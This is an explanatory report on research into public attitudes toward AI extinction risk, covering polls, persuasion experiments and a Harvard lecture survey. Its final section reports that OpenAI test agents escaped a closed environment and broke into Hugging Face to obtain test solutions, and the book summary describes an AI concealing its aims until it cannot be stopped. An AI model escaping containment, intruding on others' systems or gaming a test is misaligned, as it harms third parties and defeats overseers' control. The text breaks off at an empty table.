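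Bender suspected that talk of mysterious AI served Google's interests, and this research gives her some support. Tully and colleagues suggest that companies selling to people who know little about AI may benefit from promoting "an aura of magic", though they say they aren't calling for companies to exploit these customers. They didn't test whether people find a product more attractive when an executive admits to not understanding it.

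Some chatbot users seem to enjoy not knowing how the chatbots work. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, dating from November 2022 to June 2025. It used a language model to identify the problems users reported and sort them into seven categories. Problems with explaining how a chatbot works or what its answers mean made up 1.23% of the total, while wrong or unreliable answers made up 61.3% on average across the chatbots.

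One user thought most people want summaries, not "the entire thinking logic". Another compared ChatGPT to a shapeless spider and wrote, "I'd rather not know its true form." The researchers didn't count how many people felt this way, and they paraphrased the posts to protect the users, so the quotations are approximate.

The figure of 1.23% probably understates complaints about opacity, because a separate category for accountability and transparency, which averaged 16.1%, also covers some of them. The language model put problems in the right category 87% of the time in a test on 200 examples, and errors at that rate could greatly change the size of such a small category. Reddit users who discuss chatbots have also mostly decided to use them already. Still, opacity troubled them far less often than wrong answers did.

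### A tool people choose and a technology they can't refuse

The results are less contradictory if people judge an AI tool differently from AI as a force in society. Not understanding AI may make a tool more appealing but the technology as a whole more frightening. Someone who finds a chatbot baffling can still enjoy it and stop using it at any time, but they can't opt out of AI's effects on the job market or decide how fast companies develop it.

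This would explain why the people who knew least were both more enthusiastic and more afraid, and how ChatGPT use could more than double among Americans while Pew's measure of concern stayed flat. It also fits the difference between parole and photo sorting, since a prisoner can't decline the algorithm, though that difference may also arise because parole matters far more.

*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people often reject an algorithm after seeing it make a single mistake. They were much more willing to use one if they could adjust its predictions, even slightly, but people have no similar way to adjust the course of AI development.

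People who like AI tools are much less afraid of the technology, as Slovic's tradition would predict. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a statistical model of survey answers to estimate that 23.3% of people who strongly agree that AI makes life easier also strongly fear that it will become uncontrollable. The estimate was 63.9% for people who reject its usefulness. Learning that nobody understands how AI works could still affect people's views of the tools and of the technology differently.

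None of these studies was designed to test that. Tully and colleagues came closest, because they asked the same people about using AI and about its effect on humanity. But they measured fear only to rule it out as an explanation for their main result, and they didn't vary how mysterious the AI was or how much say people had over it.

In a direct test, researchers would tell a random half of participants that even an AI system's makers can't explain its answers. They would also vary whether people could refuse to use the system, then ask everyone whether they would use it and how worried they were about where AI is heading. If the distinction is right, hearing that the system can't be explained should barely reduce people's willingness to use a tool they can refuse, but should increase their worry about AI in general. If people dislike opacity in itself, it should also make them less willing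 to use the tool.

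## Experiments on whether warnings about AI change minds

The best-known warning that AI experts have issued together is a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It urged the world to treat the danger of extinction from AI as a priority, along with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, the heads of three leading AI companies and hundreds of others, some of them professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. No leader of Meta had signed, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

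The organisers wrote in a preamble that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they hoped a short statement would open up discussion, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The signatories gave no reasons, put no number on the risk and did not mention opacity, so readers could judge the statement only by who had signed it.

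Three days later Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, began polling American adults on the same sentence. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) estimated from 2,407 responses that 59% of adults agreed with it and 26% disagreed. In a poll of voters that July, 70% agreed, and in 2024 about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023) found that 36% of those who disagreed said other problems mattered more, often climate change, and another 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

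These polls don't show that the statement persuaded anyone, because many of the people who agreed with it might have agreed before the centre published it. Worry barely changed, with 71% of adults in April and 68% in June worrying at most "only a little bit" about AI in their daily lives.

### Eleven arguments and 500 people

Researchers can test whether a warning changes minds by questioning people before and after they read it, or by comparing people who read it with people who didn't. In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young used the before-and-after method for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. They had listed ten arguments that AI threatens humanity and wanted to know whether the ones they thought weakest would also fail to persuade the public. They call the survey "small and scrappy" in their account, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*.

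About 570 Americans took part in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered". They then each read one argument, commented on it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the estimate again. Ten of the arguments came from the list. The eleventh was a dummy about AI's possible contribution to music production, which the researchers introduced, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity.

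In the main round, 65% of participants gave the same estimate both times, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. Roughly 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in fifteen. The average estimate rose by about 1.3% (probably percentage points), from a starting average of 24% across the survey. The starting median was 11%.

Even this small rise is hard to interpret, because the answer format also affected people's estimates. Those who used a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to select the same number twice. Those who chose from buttons gave much lower initial estimates. Young suspected that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

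The dummy argument about music ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates of extinction risk but third from the top for being compelling. Participants may have meant that it made a good case for AI music, rather than for fearing extinction. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Asking people whether they find a warning compelling is therefore a poor way to learn whether it changed their beliefs.

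The arguments that raised estimates most were about human activity getting out of hand:

- People who gain great power through AI might choose a future that everyone else would consider a catastrophe.
- AI might speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies.
- Events might move too fast for people to control them.

Arguments that AI systems would become a rival to humanity came next. This order resembles poll results in which people fear misuse of AI more than AI acting on its own. "Powerful black boxes" was among the weakest arguments, and "expert opinion" was the weakest.

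If AI Impacts divided participants in the main round evenly among the arguments, about 45 people saw each one, and only about 16 of them changed their estimate. The order of the list could have been different if a few of the participants had been different people.

### The black-box argument

AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* sets out the black-box argument in four steps. People have mostly developed technology by understanding how it works. Developers make AI systems by repeatedly adjusting them, so "the mechanisms the systems themselves ultimately use are not understood by human developers". Systems that nobody understands are more likely to have unwanted effects. If such systems are powerful, those effects may be catastrophic.

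This argument is close to Amodei's case that many of AI's risks result from opacity, but it is much shorter and lacks his examples. Its poor result fits the hypothesis that opacity alone adds little to unease. But the argument also ends in catastrophe, and the hypothesis predicts that alarm rises much more when a speaker combines opacity with lost control. Alarm may not have risen that way because the argument doesn't describe how the catastrophe would happen. The argument about speed, which did better, describes people losing control step by step as events outpace them.

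In the first round, with about 40 participants, Grace and Young printed counterarguments under each argument. One counterargument to the black-box argument was that people have long used things they didn't fully understand, such as biological products and aspirin. After reading, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them. Chance would produce a split that uneven only about one time in 80. Estimates rose overall in later rounds, when the researchers removed the counterarguments. The counterarguments may not explain the whole difference, because the first round was small and took place at a different time from the others.

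Outside a survey, people often hear a rebuttal soon after a warning. For example, David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering the day after Clark published his speech. Tests that show people only the warning may therefore overstate how much it would alarm them in ordinary life.

### Why expert opinion came last

According to the expert-opinion argument, AI researchers, forecasters, specialists in AI risk and some social scientists are best placed to judge the risk, and typical members of these groups put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on extinction or something similar. Another version from August 2024, AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, puts the figure at "0.4% to 5%". AI Impacts does not specify which wording participants read.

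Several readers of the results thought the experts' figure itself had brought participants' estimates down. Half of the participants started at 11% or higher, and someone who guesses 24% and then learns that a typical expert says 5% has good reason to lower their estimate. On this explanation, participants did listen to the experts, and the experts were less worried than they were. Elsey and Moss also found high estimates of extinction by 2100, with a median of 15% and an average of 26%, although the most common answer was about 1%.

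If this explanation is right, people who started above 5% would tend to lower their estimates, and people who started below it would tend to raise them. AI Impacts has made its data available, so this can be checked, though 45 people are too few for a firm answer. A better test would vary the 5% figure, or replace the typical expert with a named one who gives a much higher estimate.

Distrust of experts could also account for the result. Readers of LessWrong, an online forum where people have discussed AI risk for years, voted on the same list in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* and also found expert opinion the least compelling. Some said that AI experts had a poor record of forecasting, and others objected to arguing from authority. One reader wrote that expert opinion is an argument for people who are not well informed. If so, the general public should have found it more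 useful than the forum did, but it came last with them too. Distrust of AI companies is a less likely cause, since the experts cited are researchers and forecasters, not company heads.

The 5% figure is the most plausible explanation, since it accounts for why this argument did worse than the others, but in such a small group the difference could also be due to chance. Either way, we can learn little from the result about the 2023 statement, which contained no figure that could lower anyone's estimate. The result matters more for journalists and campaigners who quote the 5% figure to show how worried AI researchers are, because many of their readers may already have a higher number in mind.

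People who say there is a 24% chance of extinction also probably don't expect it the way they expect rain. If they did, far more than a third of adults would have told Rethink Priorities that they worried about AI more than a little. Learning that experts say 5% might lower people's estimates without changing how they feel.

### News articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of extinction risk, found much larger effects. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes a study by Alexia Georgiadis in which 500 Americans and Dutch people, in groups of 50, read an article or watched a video about the danger. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, about five times the rise AI Impacts found.

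Full articles and videos may persuade better than a few numbered steps. However, the study had no control group, so it is unclear how much the estimates would have risen if participants had watched something unrelated. People who have just seen a video about extinction can also guess what answer the researchers hope for. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey, which also asked the question twice, could guess this too, but a vivid video probably makes the purpose more obvious.

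In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items, several featuring named experts, on 350 Americans. On a scale from 0 to 10, concern rose by 1.5 points among people who watched the computer scientist Stuart Russell on CNN, by 1.3 among those who saw Gary Marcus on CNBC, and by 0.9 after a Fox News article about Hinton. Over 80% of participants had some trust in CNN, CNBC, *Time* and *The Economist*, compared with 55% to 62% for Fox News. The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets have more effect.

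Two articles from *Time* are evidence that trust isn't the whole explanation. The average estimate of extinction risk rose by 11 points after an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that AI development must stop altogether, and by about 4 points after an article on uncontrollable AI by two other writers. The outlet was the same, so the difference must come from the articles or from chance. With 50 people in each group, chance alone could produce a large difference.

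Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave each of 100 people one of four short texts, including one about experts' concerns. Afterwards 79% said the text had made them more concerned, and the differences between the texts could be due to chance. But he asked people directly whether their concern had increased, and some participants were his friends and family. AI Impacts asked people for an estimate before and after, and only 20% raised theirs.

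### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Emily Bender and other critics argue that warnings about extinction do harm by drawing attention away from problems AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest tests of this claim. These were three survey experiments, in which randomly chosen groups see different texts, with 10,800 people in total. They ran between February and June 2024, with Americans in all three and British people also in the second.

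Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

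The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read about catastrophe, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would appear significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

| What people rated | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
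| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

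The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. A rise of 0.25 on a five-point scale is equivalent to one person in four moving up one step. Ratings of present harms also mostly rose, though usually by too little to rule out chance. The exception was a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Every group, including the one that had just read about catastrophe, rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe.

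This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence against the critics' wider complaint, which also concerns what newspapers print and where money goes. A survey respondent can rate both kinds of danger highly, but editors and legislators have limited space and time, so they have to choose between them.

The wording of the main question is also a problem. Participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, and Hoes and Gilardi concluded after the first experiment that this mixed up an outcome's likelihood with its severity. Someone can also believe that AI is capable of causing a catastrophe without worrying about it, so the experiments measure belief in the danger better than they measure fear.

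### Jobs and children against extinction

Campaigners care more about whether people act on a warning than whether they believe it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested this for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand stronger rules on AI. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

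Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling. People can't rate every message highly, because they have to choose between them. A message people often pick as the best and seldom as the worst gets a high score, and one they pick equally often as best and worst scores around zero.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction got a moderate response. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and extinction, and extinction came last. Extinction ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

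The scores are relative, so they don't show that the extinction messages failed to move anyone or that the job messages moved people much. Trippenbach and colleagues say they aimed to find which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact their representative, but they did not count signatures or letters. The AI Impacts dummy argument is a reason to be cautious about asking people what they find compelling. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

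Each theme also had only three messages. One message about mental health, in which a user says that an AI therapist made them doubt what was real, scored badly enough to lower the whole theme's average. Without it, the theme averaged about zero. A better-written message about extinction might also have scored higher.

Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they think extinction is a real danger. They want people to press for rules against everyday harms because some of those rules, such as independent audits and safety tests before release, would also guard against catastrophe. They set out to validate a strategy they already favoured, and they chose the themes and wrote the messages. But campaigners also need to know what works, and the result goes against the researchers' own experience, since they write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act.

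### Three psychological explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why people respond poorly to warnings about extinction. They admit that they inferred these reasons from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence that they apply to AI.

The first explanation, that people avoid reminders of death, fits these results poorly. Terror management theory, a body of work in psychology, holds that such reminders make people defensive and attached to the views they already have. If thoughts of death put people off, messages about children and weapons of mass destruction should have done badly too. But messages about children did well, and people in the focus groups repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than those about extinction.

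Their second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves ever faster feels unrealistic. This might explain why people think extinction is far off. It fits the job results less well, since a forecast that AI will replace most workers also depends on fast progress. But people who have already seen a chatbot do part of their work may not need to imagine that progress.

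The results best fit the third explanation, that people engage more with things they can relate to their own lives. Most people have a job or a child, or know someone who does. Older respondents with adult children responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children. Many of them must be retired, so concern for their families probably matters as much as concern for themselves.

Trippenbach and colleagues give little weight to the simpler possibility that many people think extinction is unlikely or less urgent than other problems. Moss and Sleegers found that these were the two most common reasons people gave for disagreeing with the 2023 statement. Neither involves a failure of reasoning, and campaigners who treat disagreement as a psychological barrier may overlook them.

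Even among people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction, many don't treat it as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the beginning of June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause extinction but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

### Repeated warnings and trusted insiders

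Most of these tests measured people's answers within minutes of one short text, so they don't show whether repeated warnings become more or less persuasive. The nearest thing to a long-term measurement is a survey question that the Existential Risk Observatory has used since December 2022. The organization asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who listed AI or something similar without prompting rose from 7% at first to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% after the summer of 2026, according to Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

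Each of these figures comes from a small online sample, and the Observatory calls its method rough, but chance can't explain a rise from 7% to 34%. Pew's measure of concern was flat over much of the same period. The two results are compatible, because people can learn to associate AI with extinction without becoming more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The rise also doesn't show that warnings caused it. ChatGPT spread in the same years, and the Observatory suspects faster progress in AI and the security incidents of 2026 as causes.

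Reading a written summary is also different from hearing someone make the case in person, as a Harvard audience did in March 2026, or watching a real incident unfold. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) used one such incident in its messages that summer.

Expert warnings can also have effects without changing many minds among the public. Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI in November 2023, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits that year's expert warnings with prompting governments to act so quickly. The warnings did come first, but ministers had also seen ChatGPT's success, which might have been enough to prompt them. If the warnings did matter, a survey of ordinary voters would have missed their main effect.

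None of these experiments isolated the effect of who gives the warning. AI Impacts cited a typical member of several groups of experts, with no name or face. The Observatory used well-known people, but each appeared in a different article or video with a different message. To find out whether someone who has worked at an AI company is more persuasive, researchers would have to keep the words the same and change only the speaker.

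## A Harvard audience hears the case for extinction, March 2026

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard University by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. He summarised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him about it. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, so their study measures the effect of an hour of argument, whereas most earlier experiments used a few paragraphs of text.

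The book's thesis, quoted in full in a *Book review* on LessWrong, is that if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book review*, MIRI is deliberately blunt because it thinks the public is tired of hedged messages and might act if someone put the case plainly. More moderate campaigners think caution keeps governments, universities and companies willing to listen.

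### From "grown" AI to extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares define superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and "steering", which means bringing about the outcomes it aims for. Their argument has six steps:

1. Companies can build superintelligence with something like today's methods.
2. They would grow it, not design it. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI development to natural selection, much as Hinton did, and stress that developers don't know what structures training finds.
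3. The system would develop drives. In *The Road to Wanting*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that wanting things is an effective way to get things done, which is why natural selection hit on it repeatedly.
4. These drives would match the goal of training only roughly, and would diverge from it once the system became very capable. Their example in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* is that evolution favoured people who passed on their genes but gave them a separate desire for hot meals, and people eventually invented birth control.
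5. A superintelligence with aims nobody chose would do better without humans in its way, and it would win any conflict with them.
6. Humanity would get no second attempt. The AI would hide its aims until nobody could stop it, and nobody would survive the failure to learn from it.

Step 2 is the claim that AI systems are opaque. The mismatch in step 4 could arise even if developers could read a model's aims, but they would then have a chance of noticing it before release. Step 6 depends on opacity, because an AI could not hide its aims from people who could see them. Steps 1, 3 and 5 concern what companies can build, why capable systems would have goals, and who would win, none of which involves opacity. Opacity is not enough to cause extinction, since today's chatbots are opaque and can't kill everyone. It may not be necessary either, since developers might understand a superintelligence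 perfectly and still be unable to change its aims, or its owner might want it to do harm.

Amodei's essay shares much of steps 2 and 4, but he concluded that companies should hurry to understand their models. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty banning superintelligence. According to *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they hope to bring 100,000 people to Washington to demand one. The reviewer also complains that readers would learn that AIs are "black boxes" and "grown not crafted", but not how training could misalign them. If this one critic is right, readers remember that AIs are opaque and remember the book's conclusion, but miss the steps between them.

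The word "grown" conveys something people find hard to grasp. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Trott observes that we tend to assume anything humans have made can be explained in mechanical terms. But the word doesn't help with the later steps of the argument, and many readers may not accept even the first. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a critical review in The Argument, suggests that most people are less scared than Yudkowsky because they don't really believe anyone can or will build superintelligence.

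### Would human writing make AI more human?

At Harvard, Kestin objected to step 4 on the grounds that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better placed than earlier kinds of AI to interpret human goals and values. *A "Bitter Lesson" Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* goes further and predicts that larger language models would by default be about as well or badly aligned as humans. *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard, and How to Make it Easier* proposes also training a model on many examples of well-behaved AI. Developers would then mainly have to make clear to the model that it is an AI and should act like one.

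Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* with the example of an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. She doesn't get drunk herself, and if she did, she would confuse one drunk with another and her predictions would get worse. Training likewise rewards a model for predicting angry or kind people, not for being angry or kind. People predict each other partly by sharing feelings, but this works because human brains are alike, and a language model starts out nothing like a human.

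This is a good answer to the claim that a model which understands human values will share them. It is weaker against the possibility that some human traits carry over to the model. Being drunk would make the actress's predictions worse, but concern for other people needn't make a model's predictions worse, so it isn't clear why training would remove it. Yudkowsky and Soares also call what lies behind the model's "mask" unknown, then say it is not very human-like. If nobody can read a model's aims, nobody can be sure that they are alien. That uncertainty may be reason enough for caution, but it doesn't support the certainty in the book's title.

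### Other objections

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* argues that training a model for a task is more like selective breeding than natural selection. Breeders have a purpose and can change course when they dislike the result. Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate this sort of objection in their supplement, where they argue that any method of growing a superintelligence is likely to run into complications, even one with no parallel in biology. That may be true, but without the natural selection analogy they need other evidence that the complications would be fatal. The breeding analogy also has a weakness, because an AI might hide its dispositions until it is too powerful to correct, and dogs don't do this with their breeders.

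A second complaint is about evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises the book for relying on parables and offering no theory that data could test. One of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made a similar objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Scripps News also asked how software could physically kill everyone. Soares suggested that a self-improving AI might create its own life forms in an automated laboratory. Thomas Larsen, a former MIRI employee, thought it might trick a person into making and releasing a virus.

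Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replied that assembling a pathogen requires the right sequence, temperature and environment, and that one misplaced piece ruins it. If this were easy, he said, drug design would be easy too. His point is a reason to doubt that an AI of roughly human ability could build a pathogen, but a weaker reason to doubt that an AI much better than any biologist could. Nobody can test what such an AI could do, which is Khlaaf's complaint. Steps 3 and 4 are easier to test, because researchers can look for unwanted drives in existing models.

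Lawfare argues that the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Doubts like these compound. The thesis begins with "if", so it assumes step 1. Someone who gives each of the other five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance of extinction at 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Reaching 77% would require 95% confidence in each of those five steps.

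*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies the same reasoning to the hope that a race to superintelligence will end well, which also depends on several things going right. It argues that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that all of them will, so the race has at least a 10% chance of ending in ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill, whose criticism prompted the reply, responded that the book does not argue for a 10% chance. He is right, although many people would want drastic action at 10%.

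### What the survey found

Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected counterarguments beforehand from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. Audience members answered a poll anonymously on their phones. The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming companies developed AI largely unimpeded. The seven possible answers ranged from "under 5%" to "above 95%".

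Before the talk, 129 audience members answered, and 113 answered afterwards. The researchers could match 89 people who did both. Only four were undergraduates, and about half worked outside academia. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The mean, which the researchers calculated from the band midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them.

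| How much people had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Same | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

The last row includes one person who had heard nothing about the subject before and who raised their estimate.

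*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests that the experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments. Another explanation is that they had already heard the arguments. Only two of the ten changed their answers, and if each was equally likely to go up or down, there was a one in four chance that both would go down. The pattern among everyone else is clearer, and the people who knew least changed their answers the most.

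The share of people who were "very" or "completely" confident in their estimates also rose, from 17% to 28%, and confidence rose most among those who had heard only a little. The share who strongly agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

### Why the median moved by a whole band

A median can jump even when most people don't change their answers. With 89 people, the median is the 45th-lowest estimate. Before the talk, about 38 people chose a band below 40%, and the median was in the 40–60% band. Afterwards, about 31 people were below 40%, and the median was in the 60–80% band.

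For the median to rise from 50% to 70%, the number of people answering 60% or more had to go from at most 44 of the 89 to at least 45. In principle, one person crossing that line could have done it. The median couldn't have risen by less, because people chose bands and the next midpoint above 50% was 70%.

The rise of 6.4 points in the mean is therefore a better summary than a rise "from 50% to 70%". It also shows that at least one person moved up by two bands or more. If all 29 people who went up had made the largest single-band move, 20 points, and all six who went down had made the smallest, 10 points, the mean would have risen by only 5.8 points.

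Chance is a poor explanation for the overall rise. If the 35 people who changed their answers had been equally likely to raise or lower them, 29 or more would have raised them only about once in 17,000 times. But this calculation doesn't show why their answers rose.

### Other reasons the estimates could have risen

Like the Existential Risk Observatory's test of articles and videos, the study had no control group, and the audience could tell which answer the speaker hoped for. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree but doesn't remove it, because people who have listened sympathetically for an hour may want to answer consistently with that. Soares, the speaker, co-wrote both the book and the study, and Kestin, the moderator, co-wrote the study. Neither was a neutral observer, though they published their questions and discuss most of these limits.

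Forty people answered only the first survey. They may have left early or been less impressed. If all of them had kept their original estimates, the rise would have been smaller, with 22% of the 129 people raising their estimates instead of 33%.

The researchers waited until after the talk to ask people how much they had known beforehand. Someone who had just heard a striking new argument might have decided they had known little before, which would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they were.

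People who choose to attend a lecture with such a title, including newcomers to the subject, also differ from the public. Their average estimate before the talk was about twice the 24% that Americans gave in the AI Impacts survey. The result is decent evidence that a long, live argument can move interested people further than a paragraph can. But the researchers didn't check whether the change lasted, and they didn't ask how worried people were or which step of the argument had persuaded them.

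### What AI researchers estimate

Kestin and Soares adapted their main question from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The researchers' median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. AI Impacts carried out a newer round in December 2024 and released it in September 2026. The median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

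The doubling of the median exaggerates the change, much as the median did at Harvard. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance, so the median only just reached 10%. The mean rose by about two points. The answers were more than 18 months old when published, so they can't reflect the advances and security incidents of 2026.

AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, but only about 10% replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to. In a discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered the possibility that they were three times as likely to reply. In that case, the share giving at least a 10% chance would fall from about 40% to about 20%. The same assumption would cut the newer 51% to about 26%, still a large minority. Portfolio also reports that staff at the leading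 AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

Some people who have worked at these companies give much higher figures. In interviews published by the non-profit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% and Neel Nanda at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not a representative sample.

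The Harvard audience's starting median of 50% is far above the researchers' 10%, but the surveys differ in ways that probably widen the gap. The researchers could enter any number and didn't have to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. The Harvard audience chose from bands with descriptions, and the band from 20% to 40% was described as "possible but unlikely". Someone who chose that band because the description matched their view would have given an estimate at least twice the researchers' median.

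Researchers, like the public, worry more about other things than extinction. In the December 2024 survey, 83% thought AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. They split almost evenly on whether AI should develop faster (34%), slower (34%) or at the current pace (29%). Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher can have a different main concern and still think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe.

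More recent surveys cover different dangers. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and 30.4% found it very plausible that AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk if current trends continue. The study's examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. A financial crash could qualify without killing anyone, so the result isn't comparable to the estimates of extinction.

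## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, and focus groups react, summer 2026

In July 2026, four months after the Harvard lecture, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI model set up to carry out a task in steps, using software tools, without a person approving each step. The damage was limited, but people who warn about loss of control now had a real event to point to, which they had mostly lacked before. Engagious, a firm that tests messages on focus groups, was running sessions on AI risk that summer and rewrote its script around the incident halfway through.

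### The break-in

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. To measure everything the models could do, the company had switched off the safeguards that stop customers from using them for hacking, and it relied on a closed environment to keep them off the internet. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that the agents escaped this environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them. A research prototype that the company never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, did the rest.

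The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's later technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
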